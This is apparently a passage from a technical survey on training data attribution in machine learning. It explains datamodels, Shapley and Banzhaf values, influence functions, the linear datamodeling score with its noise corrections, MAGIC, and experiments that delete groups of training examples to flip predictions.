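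Ilyas and colleagues make a similar argument about a typical photograph of a plane against a blue sky. Large subsets always contain enough similar planes that no single one seems to matter, even though together they matter a lot. Small subsets sometimes leave out most of these planes, so the regression can attribute part of the effect to each. For an unusual photograph that depends on a few training images, large subsets work better because fewer other things vary.

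To compare subset fractions, they trained 1.5 million CIFAR-10 networks on 10% subsets, 750,000 on 20% and 600,000 on 75%, in addition to the 300,000 trained on 50% subsets. Datamodels fitted at different fractions gave their largest weights to different images. For one query, the 10% datamodel found a set of near-duplicates that the 50% datamodel missed, and for some other queries the reverse was true. In a simulation with linear regression, small subsets gave better predictions about large groups of similar examples and large subsets about small groups, which fits the same explanation.

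The best α therefore depends on the goal. It should be as high as the budget allows for approximating a leave-one-out effect, but lower for finding all the examples that support a prediction, including those that could replace one another. Running the experiment at two values of α is useful because an example whose effect shrinks as α rises probably has substitutes.

### Shapley and Banzhaf values

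Some researchers average over all subset sizes instead of choosing one. The *Shapley value* comes from cooperative game theory, where it was originally used to divide a team's winnings among its players. For training data, it is the average effect of adding example i to a random subset of the other examples, where every size is equally likely, as is every subset of a given size. The Shapley values of all the examples add up to the difference between the readout with the full training set and the readout with no training data. This makes them suitable for dividing credit, unlike leave-one-out effects.

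Feldman and Zhang's influence at α = 0.5 is close to the *Banzhaf value*, which averages an example's effect over all subsets equally. Almost all subsets of a large training set contain close to half of it, so weighting all subsets equally amounts to using half-size subsets. Feldman and Zhang remark that their influence is closely related to the Shapley value, which they describe as this equal average over subsets. The Shapley value comes from the same theory but gives equal weight to each subset size, so a subset fraction of 0.1 counts as much as one of 0.5.

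The difference can be large. For k interchangeable images, averaging (1 − α)^(k−1) over all α from 0 to 1 gives each image a Shapley value of 1/k, so ten images get 0.1 each, for a total of 1. Their Banzhaf values are (1/2)⁹, or about 0.002 each, for a total of only 0.02. Half-size subsets approximate the Shapley value well when an example's effect changes little with subset size, but they miss most of the value of large groups of similar examples.

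The Banzhaf value, however, is much easier to estimate. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) shows that comparing models trained with and without an example estimates the value directly when every subset is equally likely. The number of training runs needed to estimate all n values to a given precision grows only with the logarithm of n. The paper also proves that the same comparison cannot give the Shapley value, no matter how the subsets are drawn.

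They then measured how consistently each kind of value ranked 20 CIFAR-10 images across five repetitions with different training seeds, using accuracy on held-out images as the readout. The average rank correlation was about 0.001 for leave-one-out effects, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values. Wang and Jia explain this with a theorem that, within a broad family of values that includes these three, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest disturbance to the readouts before two examples can change places. The theorem applies to values calculated from all 2ⁿ subsets, which are too many to train on for a realistic dataset. In practice, much of the stability probably comes from using every run in every estimate, which averages out more of the noise.

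### Subset training as a randomized experiment

Training models on random subsets is like running a medical trial that tests thousands of drugs at once, where each model is a patient and each training example is a drug. Because the drugs are assigned at random, patients who received a given drug don't differ systematically from those who didn't in the other drugs they took. Comparing the average outcomes of these two groups is therefore a fair way to estimate the drug's effect.

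Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, average over several subset sizes for this reason. They studied a CIFAR-10 training set into which someone had inserted harmful images to cause a particular mistake. Randomly removing up to half of the training data did not affect the mistake, so experiments with large subsets would have found no effect. The effects appeared when the subsets held between 10% and 50% of the data, a range that nobody could have known in advance.

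For each model, Lin and colleagues choose a probability p at random, usually from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and then include each example with probability p. They call an example's average effect over these subsets its *average marginal effect*. If p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average marginal effect equals the Shapley value.

Comparing models that trained on an example with those that didn't is misleading when subset sizes vary. Suppose half the models train on 20% of the data and half on 80%, and they get a query right 60% and 90% of the time, respectively. Suppose also that example i has no effect. Of the models that trained on i, 80% had large subsets, so they average 84% accuracy. Of those that didn't, only 20% had large subsets, so they average 66%. Example i seems to raise accuracy by 18 percentage points, but the difference comes entirely from subset size.

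Lin and colleagues correct for this by changing how the regression encodes whether an example is present. Up to a constant factor, they record 1/p for an example that is present and −1/(1 − p) for one that is absent. An example's presence then counts for more when it was unlikely, and the contributions from subset size cancel. In the case above, the estimated effect becomes zero.

Lin and colleagues fit the weights with lasso, as Ilyas and colleagues do. If only k of the N examples have any effect, the number of models needed is proportional to k·log N. Going from 50,000 examples to 5 million, with the same k, would raise the number of models by only about 43%. Lin and colleagues call the assumption that only k examples matter strong, although they prove a version for cases where it holds only approximately. It is reasonable for a handful of planted images, but less so for the photograph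 of a plane, where hundreds of other images each contribute a little support.

To limit false positives, they add decoy examples, called *knockoffs*, to the regression. Each decoy is a column that looks like a record of which models trained on an example but is unrelated to the training, so any weight it receives must come from noise. An experimenter can control the expected share of false discoveries by accepting only real examples whose weights clearly exceed those of their decoys. Because the decoys measure the noise in the same regression, the experimenter doesn't need to know it in advance, as Feldman and Zhang's fixed threshold requires.

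All of these methods estimate average effects over many models, whereas *Data Shapley in One Training Run* proposes scores for one particular network. The method calculates Shapley values for each weight update in a single run and adds them up. At each update, the values depend on how the query loss would have changed if only some of the batch had contributed. This needs no retraining and can take hardly longer than normal training. But each calculation starts from the weights the original run had reached, so unlike retraining, it leaves out how a missing example would have changed later updates.

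## Using retrained models to test cheaper estimates of influence

Few people can train thousands of models to explain one network, so most attribution methods work from a single training run or from the finished weights alone. To test the scores these methods produce, researchers delete some examples, retrain the network and see whether the scores predicted the result. Early tests deleted one example at a time, and the predictions for neural networks usually looked poor, partly because of problems with the scores and partly because of problems with the test itself.

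### Influence functions in one formula

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect of example i on the loss for query q as

effect ≈ (1/n) × g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(i)

Here n is the number of training examples. The *gradient* g(i) lists, for each weight, how fast the loss on example i rises as that weight increases, and g(q) is the same list for the query. The *Hessian*, H, is a table of the curvatures of the average training loss. The gradients and the Hessian come from the trained model, so the formula needs no retraining.

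When example i is deleted, training no longer pushes the weights to lower the loss on i, so they move in a direction that raises it. They move far in directions where the training loss is nearly flat and only a little where it curves steeply. Multiplying g(i) by H⁻¹ gives this movement, and multiplying the movement by g(q) gives the change in the query's loss.

In the earlier example of the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the model's only weight is the fitted constant, 4. If the loss on each number is half its squared distance from the constant, the curvature is 1 and the slope for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula predicts that deleting the 10 moves the constant by −6/4 = −1.5, but the true change is −2. The formula takes the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight in the loss and extends it in a straight line to full deletion. In regression, the exact formula also divides by 1 − h, where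 h is the leverage. With 1,000 numbers instead of four, h is 0.001, so this division hardly changes the result.

For a network with a million weights, the matrix of curvatures H has a trillion entries, too many to store or invert. Koh and Liang instead approximate H⁻¹g(q) iteratively, without building H. Each step multiplies H by a vector, which takes about as long as computing a gradient. They do this approximation once per query, then multiply the result by each training example's gradient.

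### From a close match to "fragile"

Koh and Liang first tested the formula on logistic regression, whose loss was strictly convex, as the theory requires. They trained a model with 7,840 weights on 55,000 MNIST images to classify the ten digits. For one misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the measured changes.

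Koh and Liang had to adjust the formula for their convolutional network, where the correlation was 0.86 after continued training. The network's loss curved downwards in some directions, so they added a constant of 0.01 to the curvature in every direction, which is called *damping*. The formula can also be inaccurate when a convex loss has a kink. For a support vector machine, a classifier with such a loss, it greatly overestimated the effects until they replaced the kink with a smooth bend, after which the correlation was 0.95.

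Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested a wider range of networks and came to a pessimistic conclusion about the accuracy of influence estimates. They started with Iris, a set of measurements of 150 flowers, and a network so small that they could compute the Hessian exactly. After each deletion they continued training for 7,500 steps. The rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making it eight layers deep also lowered it considerably.

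Each of these correlations covers only the top sixth of the training examples, at most 25 flowers, so a figure such as 0.56 could easily be off by 0.15. But the decline with width was steady, and the loss became more sharply curved as the network got deeper. Sharper curvature makes a straight-line estimate less accurate. On a small convolutional network with weight decay, similar to Koh and Liang's, the estimates for the most influential images were still accurate. Basu and colleagues also found that on ImageNet the measured effects were themselves noisy.

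Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) thought it was still unclear why influence functions are fragile. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, they examined both the estimates and the procedures used to validate them.

### The reply that influence functions answer another question

Bae and colleagues split the mismatch between influence functions and retraining into five parts:

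- The *warm-start gap* arises because retraining begins from random weights, whereas the formula describes what happens near the finished ones.
- The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which has the same effect as penalising any movement away from the finished weights.
- The *non-convergence gap* arises because the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, which it usually hasn't.
- *Linearization error* comes from replacing a curve with a straight line.
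- *Solver error* comes from approximating H⁻¹.

On tasks from simple classification to language modelling, the three gaps accounted for most of the mismatch. Linearization and solver error were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues therefore reject the label "fragile". They argue that influence functions accurately predict the results of the modified form of continued training described earlier, the proximal Bregman response function.

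This interpretation has become standard. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted it for language models, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the way to avoid the original formula's unrealistic assumptions.

The reply to Basu and colleagues is only partly convincing. Their Iris experiments continued from the finished weights, so the warm-start gap can't explain those failures. Damping might explain the low correlation without weight decay, but Basu and colleagues attribute the effect of depth partly to curvature, which counts as linearization error. Even by the reply's account, such predictions can help to find mislabeled data but measure the finished model's sensitivity to an example, not the example's contribution to it.

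### The linear datamodeling score

Testing the scores against retraining from scratch requires a larger signal than one deletion provides. The *linear datamodeling score*, or LDS, gets it by deleting many examples at once. According to *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, a 2026 paper by Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, Park and colleagues introduced the score in 2023, and it has since become the standard test. The computation has five steps:

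1. Draw M random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, usually half.
2. Train R models on each subset with different seeds and average their readouts on the query.
3. Predict the readout for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the M predictions and the M averaged readouts.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other queries, using the same trained models, and average the correlations.

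Suppose there are four training images, and an attribution method gives A a score of 1.0, B 0.2, C 0.4 and D −0.5, where a positive score means that the image should raise the margin. The six possible pairs serve as subsets:

| Subset | Predicted total | Average margin after retraining | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.2 | 3.1 | 5 | 6 |
| A, C | 1.4 | 2.2 | 6 | 5 |
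| A, D | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
| B, C | 0.6 | 1.1 | 4 | 4 |
| B, D | −0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| C, D | −0.1 | −1.0 | 2 | 1 |

Four of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4. The Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 4 / (6 × 35) = 0.89.

The score depends only on the order of the subsets, so a method can do well even if its predictions are much too small, as they are here. In practice, when Ilyas and Engstrom plotted the predictions of two popular methods against measured losses, the predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude, and the researchers had to rescale them to fit on the same graph.

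The test still takes a lot of training. One experiment in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* used 1,000 fine-tuning runs of GPT-2.

### Why half-size subsets give a stronger signal

Two random halves of a training set differ in thousands of examples. Some of the differences raise the readout and others lower it, but they rarely cancel completely. If the effects of single examples add up, and their average is zero, the standard deviation of the readout over random subsets is

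signal = √(α(1 − α) × sum of the squared effects)

where α is the subset fraction. With n effects of equal size a, this is a√n/2 for half-size subsets. For 50,000 examples it is about 112a, so the typical difference between subsets is more than a hundred times the effect of one deletion. The factor α(1 − α) is largest at one half. Subsets that leave out only 1% of the examples give a signal one fifth as large.

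The LDS tests something slightly different from leave-one-out effects. An example can affect models trained on random halves of the data but have no effect when deleted from the full set, as the interchangeable images in the previous section showed. A high LDS therefore doesn't prove that a method predicts single deletions well.

### How retraining noise lowers the score

Even with half-size subsets, the measured readouts contain retraining noise, and this lowers the LDS of every method. Vary and colleagues work out by how much. Let σ² be the variance across subsets of the true average readout, and let λσ² be the variance between seeds on the same subset. Averaging R seeds leaves a variance of σ² + λσ²/R in the measured readouts. The noise is unrelated to the attribution scores, so it doesn't change the covariance between scores and readouts. A correlation is the covariance divided by both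 standard deviations, so the Pearson correlation becomes

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

They estimated λ from three large collections of retrained models. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small image network from scratch on 300 random halves of the data with 40 seeds each, or 12,000 runs. They also fine-tuned the language model BERT on QNLI, a set of questions paired with sentences that may answer them, and GPT-2 on WikiText-2, with 8,000 runs for each. The median λ over queries, and the resulting shrinkage factors, are:

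| Dataset | Median λ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

With one seed per subset, a perfect attribution method would thus score only about 0.48 on a typical CIFAR-10 query, however many subsets the experimenter used. The fine-tuned models are probably less noisy because every run starts from the same pretrained weights, which fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that pretrained networks are more stable. For WikiText-2, the experimenters also reused each seed across subsets and removed the part of its effect that all subsets shared.

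Measured correlations shrink almost equally for methods tested on the same retrained models, so the methods' ranking should not change. Comparisons between datasets are less reliable because the shrinkage can differ. With five seeds, a method with a true correlation of 0.5 on both CIFAR-10 and QNLI would have a measured correlation of 0.39 on one and 0.49 on the other.

### Correcting the score from two seeds

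Using more seeds per subset reduces the shrinkage, but with a fixed number of runs it leaves fewer subsets, which makes the correlation less precise. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise and subtract it, a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. Two seeds per subset are enough to estimate the noise. The two readouts on a subset differ only because of noise, so half their squared difference, averaged over subsets, estimates the noise variance.

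Suppose the estimated noise variance for a single seed is 3.4, and the two-seed averages have a variance of 2.7 across subsets. Averaging two seeds halves the noise variance to 1.7, which leaves 2.7 − 1.7 = 1.0 for the signal. If the measured correlation is 0.30, the corrected correlation is 0.30 × √(2.7/1.0) = 0.49.

This corrects the Pearson correlation, whereas the LDS uses Spearman's. If predictions and readouts follow a joint normal distribution, the two are related by

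Spearman correlation = (6/π) × arcsin(Pearson correlation / 2)

so a Pearson correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.48. The distribution wasn't exactly normal, especially for WikiText-2, but the average discrepancy stayed below 0.006 in 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of seeds.

On CIFAR-10, the corrected score with two seeds had much less bias than the ordinary score with twenty. Vary and colleagues also prove bounds on the error of each method. The bound for plain averaging falls with the cube root of the number of runs, even with the best split between seeds and subsets, while the bound for the corrected score falls with the square root. Cutting the bound to a tenth therefore takes 1,000 times as many runs with plain averaging, compared with 100 times as many with the correction.

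Someone who wants to compare a new method with published results may prefer the uncorrected five-seed score. They can also estimate that score from two seeds, by estimating the true correlation and λ and then applying the shrinkage that five seeds would produce. For the same accuracy, this took 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer runs than training with five seeds.

The attribution scores are also noisy, because they depend on which trained model they were computed from. Averaging scores from several models reduces this noise. The same reasoning predicts how much averaging over more models would help, and predictions from just two models were usually within 0.008 of the measured LDS.

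### Too few subsets also lower the score

The ordinary Spearman correlation has another bias, which has nothing to do with seeds. On average, its value for M subsets differs from the value for unlimited subsets by

bias = 3(τ − ρ) / (M + 1)

where ρ is the true Spearman correlation and τ is Kendall's correlation. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs of subsets that the predictions put in the right order minus the share that they put in the wrong order. It is usually closer to zero than Spearman's, so the bias usually pulls the score down. With a joint normal distribution and ρ = 0.48, τ is 0.33. The expected score is then about 0.09 too low with four subsets and 0.004 too low with 100.

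Averaging over thousands of queries removes much of the random error but none of this bias, which was the larger problem in the experiments of Vary and colleagues. An unbiased version is easy to compute from the measured values of both correlations:

corrected score = ((M + 1) × Spearman − 3 × Kendall) / (M − 2)

On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as 96 without it. Four subsets gave a typical error of 3.2% relative to the score from all 300. That error is for an average over 2,000 queries, with 40 seeds for each subset, and four subsets would provide almost no information about a single query.

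### Why single deletions are much noisier

The λ of 3.43 for CIFAR-10 compares retraining noise with the differences between random halves of the data. Compared with the effect of one image, the noise is enormously larger. Suppose that all 50,000 images have effects of the same size, half of them positive and half negative, and that the effects add up. Each effect is then 1/112, or about 0.009, of the signal's standard deviation. If the signal has a variance of 1, the squared effect is 0.00008 and the noise variance is 3.43. The earlier formula for independent seeds gives the number of runs needed for an effect to equal two standard errors:

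R = 2 × 4 × 3.43 / 0.00008 = 343,000 runs per arm

Real effects are unequal, and larger ones need fewer runs. An image with ten times this effect would need 3,430 runs per arm. Still, someone who deletes random images and retrains a few times will find almost no correlation between the measured effects and any attribution method's estimates, because the noise variance is about 43,000 times the squared effect. With one seed, even a perfect method would have an expected correlation of only about 0.005.

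Noise matters less with smaller datasets. In the GPT2-small experiment from *LoRIF*, with 1,024 passages, an effect of typical size would be 1/16 of the signal. If λ were 0.39, as for WikiText-2, the noise variance would be about 100 times the squared effect, and averaging 50 seeds would reduce that ratio to 2. A perfect method would then score about 0.58, which makes LoRIF's 0.397 look considerably better. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different texts and the *LoRIF* runs had no dropout.

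### How well the cheaper methods do

Measured by the LDS, influence functions do better than the early tests suggested, if H⁻¹ is approximated well. The usual approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer of the network separately and makes further simplifications for convolutional layers. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* introduces ASTRA, which starts from the EK-FAC answer and improves it over a few hundred steps. Influence functions computed with ASTRA had an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several models. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the averaged score was 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

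Stopping the calculation of H⁻¹ too early is particularly harmful. With step size s and J steps, the older iterative method that Koh and Liang used behaves as if it had extra damping of 1/(sJ), which is 0.01 when s = 0.1 and J = 1,000. In a direction with a curvature of 0.0001, the gradient should be multiplied by 10,000, but this damping reduces the factor to about 99. Such nearly flat directions turned out to affect the LDS a great deal. Solver error therefore accounts for more of the problem than Bae and colleagues thought, at least when EK-FAC is used on convolutional networks.

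A method with a low LDS can still be useful. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analyse the approximations behind TRAK, which treats the network as linear in its weights and randomly compresses the gradients. They prove that these approximations can badly distort the ranking of examples, but that TRAK still separates very influential examples from unimportant ones unless the compression is too strong.

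A simulation with 200 weights compared the influence of training examples on themselves, which should be large, with their influence on unrelated queries. The ratio of the first group's 5th percentile to the second group's 95th percentile was 1.66 for the true effects and 1.11 for TRAK with gradients compressed to half their length. At a quarter of the length it was 0.89, so the groups overlapped. The proofs require fewer weights than training examples, which rules out most modern networks, although experiments on CIFAR-10 gave similar results. A method like this may be good enough for choosing which images to delete to change a prediction, even if it can't rank the remaining images.

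### Differentiating through the whole training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, is for the single-model setting described earlier, where every random choice is fixed and the test therefore has no retraining noise. It gives every training example a weight of 1 in the loss and calculates how the final readout would respond to a tiny change in each weight. Ordinary influence functions get this derivative from the curvature at the end of training, while MAGIC follows it through every update:

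1. Start with the slope of the readout with respect to the final model's weights.
2. Go back one update and calculate how each example in that batch affected the readout through it.
3. Use the same update to convert the slope into one for the weights before it.
4. Repeat until the start of training, and add up each example's contributions.

The predicted effect of deleting an example is the negative of its total, and the prediction for a group is the sum of its members' predicted effects. To save memory, the algorithm stores only some of the intermediate states and recomputes the others as needed.

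Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC's predictions with the results of retraining after random deletions of 1% of the data. The LDS was 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.97 for fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B. Existing methods reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. The comparison puts those methods at a disadvantage because they are designed to predict the average over seeds, while the test also measures how well a method predicts effects specific to one seed. But MAGIC's results show that a straight-line estimate can work very well for a neural network if the derivative is exact. The estimates get worse as the deletions grow towards 20% of the data, because the true response is curved.

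This success seems to conflict with Kwok and colleagues' finding that tiny changes early in training make a run end in a different region of low loss. The likely explanation is that MAGIC requires a smooth training procedure, which often means modifying the standard one. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the scores omit the examples' influence during those steps.

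For each query, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One CIFAR-10 query takes about 15 minutes on an A100 with MAGIC. TRAK and EK-FAC each take 20 to 100 times longer, but their computation barely increases with more queries. For all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, MAGIC would take as much computation as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs. Deleting each training image once with all randomness fixed takes 50,001 runs and measures the effects directly.

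### Sharing the calculation among many queries

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by running MAGIC's backward calculation on combinations of queries. If a training image has an influence of 0.3 on one query and 0.1 on another, a single calculation for the sum of the two readouts gives 0.4. Each combination yields a pattern of influence over the whole training set. A second calculation, run forwards through training, finds how closely each query's own influences match that pattern. The method then approximates every query's influences as a mixture of these patterns.

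They propose two ways of choosing the combinations. MAGE tries to reproduce the table of all influences with the smallest total squared error, and SPELL tries to get the highest LDS. With 500 queries and deletions of 1% of the data, the LDS was:

| Method | Backward calculations | CIFAR-10 | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
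| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

A language model with 92 million weights was fine-tuned on TinyStories, a collection of short stories. SPELL clearly beats random combinations, but with a tenth of the backward calculations it gets well under half of MAGIC's score. Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that each backward calculation takes as much computation as three to five training runs, so 50 of them take about as much as 150 to 250 runs, plus the forward calculations.

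A small total error can be misleading, as MAGE's results show. With 100 backward calculations on CIFAR-10, the square root of its total squared error was 16% of the size of the full table, yet its LDS was 0.34, below SPELL's. This can happen because influences differ greatly in size between queries. In a larger test with 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the quarter with the largest influences accounted for 99.2% of the sum of squares, so MAGE could achieve a small total error by reproducing those almost perfectly, even if it reproduced the rest poorly. With 500 backward calculations, its LDS was 0.92 for that quarter and 0.35 for the quarter with the smallest influences. MAGIC's LDS for the quarter with the smallest influences was 0.88, so they were still predictable.

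## Deleting groups of examples to change one prediction

Deleting examples one at a time can make it look as if a prediction depends on none of them. Suppose a training set contains two near-identical photographs of a boat, A and B. Retrained models classify a query photograph of the same boat correctly if at least one of them is present and incorrectly if neither is. Recording 1 for a correct classification and 0 for an incorrect one gives:

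| Photographs in the training set | Readout |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Either A or B alone is enough to keep the readout at 1, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0. But deleting both lowers the readout to 0.

Adding A raises the readout by 1 if B is absent and by 0 if B is present. A's Shapley value averages these increases over subsets of every size, so it is 1/2, and so is B's. The two values add up to 1, the correct effect of deleting both, but they incorrectly predict that deleting A alone would lower the readout by 1/2. No additive scores can correctly predict the effects of deleting A, deleting B and deleting both, because A and B would each need a score of 0 and their scores would need to add up to 1.

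Most attribution methods score each example separately and pick the highest scorers as a group. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, object that this ignores interactions between examples and can over-count near-duplicates. One of their methods, InfoLoss, picks examples one at a time and rescores the rest after each pick. An example's score is the increase in uncertainty about the query's output when the example is deleted, which is half the natural logarithm of the variance after deletion divided by the variance before. Suppose the output's variance is 1/3 with both copies of a photograph in the training set, 1/2 with one and 1 with neither. Deleting the first copy scores 0.20 and deleting the second then scores 0.35, so the second copy moves up the ranking once the first is deleted.

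### Searching for the smallest set

Ilyas and colleagues define the *data support* of a query as the smallest set of training examples whose deletion makes retrained models misclassify the query on average, meaning that their average margin over seeds is below zero. The average can be negative even when most of the models are right. For example, five models with margins of 1, 1, 1, 1 and −6 have an average margin of −0.4, although four of them classify the query correctly.

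Finding the data support exactly would mean retraining without every possible set of examples, which is hopeless for 50,000 images. Ilyas and colleagues search for a small set that works:

1. Fit a datamodel for the query and rank the training images by weight, with the most helpful first.
2. Delete the top 10 images, train 20 networks on the rest and average their margins on the query. Do the same for the top 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 640 and 1,280.
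3. Fit a line through the eight averages that never rises as the number of deletions grows, and find where it crosses zero.
4. Add 20% to that number as a safety factor.
5. Delete that many of the top images, retrain several networks and check that the average margin really is below zero.

If the average margin is 0.9 without the top 40 images and −0.3 without the top 80, the line crosses zero at 70. With the safety factor, the estimate is 84.

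When Ilyas and colleagues deleted only enough images to reach the estimated crossing point, the retrained networks misclassified 67% of the queries on average. Adding the safety factor, which meant deleting 20% more images, raised this to 92%. The lower figure is not surprising, because the average margin at the crossing point should be almost exactly zero, so small errors in the estimate determine whether it is positive or negative.

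Step 2 takes 160 training runs per query, or 48,000 for the 300 queries they studied, in addition to the runs behind the datamodels. A binary search over the number of deletions would need fewer. The number can also be estimated without more training, by adding up the largest datamodel weights until the total exceeds the query's average margin. With a margin of 2.0 and weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the estimate is four images. Across the 300 queries, these estimates correlated closely with the ones from retraining.

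### How many deletions it takes on CIFAR-10

The 300 queries were random test images, 30 from each class. For 20% of them, the estimated data support was fewer than 40 training images, or 0.08% of the training set.

For half of the queries, deleting a few hundred images was enough to change the prediction, but the paper gives two versions of the figure. It is fewer than 200 images in the introduction and the caption of the summary graph, but 250 or fewer in the section that reports the experiment. The paper equates both with 0.4% of the training set, which is 200 images; 250 would be 0.5%. The 20% safety factor might explain the difference, since it would raise 200 to 240. Either way, half of the queries depend on a set of images no larger than about 5% of one class.

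These shares may slightly overstate how easily correct predictions flip. Networks trained on the full training set had an accuracy of 93%, so about 7% of a random sample of queries would already be wrong and have a data support of zero. If the sample included such queries, deleting fewer than 40 examples would flip about 14% of the correct predictions rather than 20%.

The choice of images matters far more than the number. Ilyas and colleagues also deleted up to 2,560 images chosen at random from those with a datamodel weight of zero, and the margins hardly changed. They then compared predicted and measured effects for groups of 10 to 1,280 images, chosen by several different rankings. The correlation was 0.96, although the datamodels were fitted only to random subsets, not to targeted deletions like these. The correlation is high partly because the groups vary so much in size.

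Mislabeling training images changes predictions more effectively than deleting them. When Ilyas and colleagues relabeled the top-ranked images as the query's most likely wrong class, 35 images were enough to flip half of the predictions. Mislabeling an image removes its support for the right answer, as deletion does, but also adds support for the wrong one. Experiments with mislabeled data therefore can't show how many examples a prediction depends on.

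### Why the estimates are upper bounds

If deleting 84 images flips a prediction, the data support is at most 84. It could be much smaller, because the search tries only one set of each size, the images with the largest weights.

Suppose the margin on a query is 1.9. The training set has three copies of one photograph, which together add 2 to the margin as long as at least one is present. Four unrelated photographs add 0.6 each. In random halves of the data, a given copy changes the margin only when the other two are absent, which happens a quarter of the time, so its datamodel weight is 0.5. The ranking therefore puts the four unrelated photographs first. Deleting three of them leaves a margin of 0.1, and deleting the fourth brings it to −0.5, so the search returns a set of four. Deleting the three copies instead would bring the margin to −0.1, so the data support is three.

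The results therefore show the minimum share of predictions that are easy to flip, but they can't show that any prediction is hard to flip. If the estimate for a query is 1,000 images, many training images may support the prediction, or the ranking may have missed a smaller set that would flip it. About 8% of the estimates failed the final retraining check, so they aren't even upper bounds on the number of images that need to be removed.

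### Flipping the predictions of text classifiers

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the smallest sets of training examples whose removal would flip a prediction, without first training thousands of models. They used logistic regression to sort texts into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. The inputs were either word counts ("bag of words") or internal representations from the language model BERT. Because the loss is strictly convex, influence functions work well, and training to convergence gives the same model whatever the random seed.

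The simpler method estimates how much deleting each training text would change the predicted probability for the query. It then adds texts to the set, largest effect first, until their combined estimated effect is enough to change the predicted class. The iterative method then estimates the model's weights without that set, recalculates the effects of the texts in it, and looks for a smaller set among them. It took 2.3 passes on average.

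| Dataset and inputs | Average set size, one pass | Average set size, iterative | Queries with a set (iterative) | Queries that flipped (iterative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, word counts | 247 | 151 | 78% | 78% |
| Film reviews, BERT | 484 | 303 | 79% | 72% |
| Essay grades, word counts | 352 | 134 | 12% | 11% |
| Essay grades, BERT | 484 | 135 | 9% | 8% |
| Emotions, word counts | 500 | 345 | 91% | 91% |
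| Emotions, BERT | 524 | 327 | 83% | 71% |
| Hate speech, word counts | 808 | 415 | 67% | 60% |
| Hate speech, BERT | 546 | 239 | 53% | 44% |
| Tweets, word counts | 345 | 177 | 99% | 91% |
| Tweets, BERT | 858 | 569 | 90% | 68% |

The last two columns are shares of all test texts. Yang and colleagues conclude that retraining without the set almost always flips the prediction. This is true for most of the rows but overstates the success rate for the tweets with BERT inputs, where about a quarter of the sets failed. The larger sets from the simpler method failed less often there and flipped the prediction for 73% of all queries. Both methods stop as soon as the estimated effect is just large enough, so a small error in the estimate can mean that the prediction doesn't flip. A safety factor like the one for CIFAR-10 would probably have helped.

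Some predictions seemed to depend on a single text. The model wrongly classified one favourable film review as negative. Deleting one negative training review, which also mentioned sex and drugs, would have corrected the error, according to the iterative method's estimate. In another case, deleting one training essay would have raised a student's essay to an A. Yang and colleagues suggest that people could challenge automated decisions by arguing that the texts in such sets are mislabeled or irrelevant.

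They also found that some confident predictions had small flipping sets, so the predicted probability doesn't fully show how much a decision depends on a few texts. But a prediction may have several flipping sets, and someone defending the decision could point to another one. For a neural network, the set might also change with the random seed.

### Testing attribution methods by the predictions they flip

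Finding a flipping set depends on ranking the examples well, so researchers also use deletion to compare rankings. If deleting the 100 examples ranked highest by one attribution method flips more predictions than deleting the 100 ranked highest by another, the first method is better at finding the examples that matter most.

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) used this test for their method, SOURCE, in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. SOURCE approximates an example's effect on every later training update without storing every intermediate state of the network. It divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as roughly constant within each.

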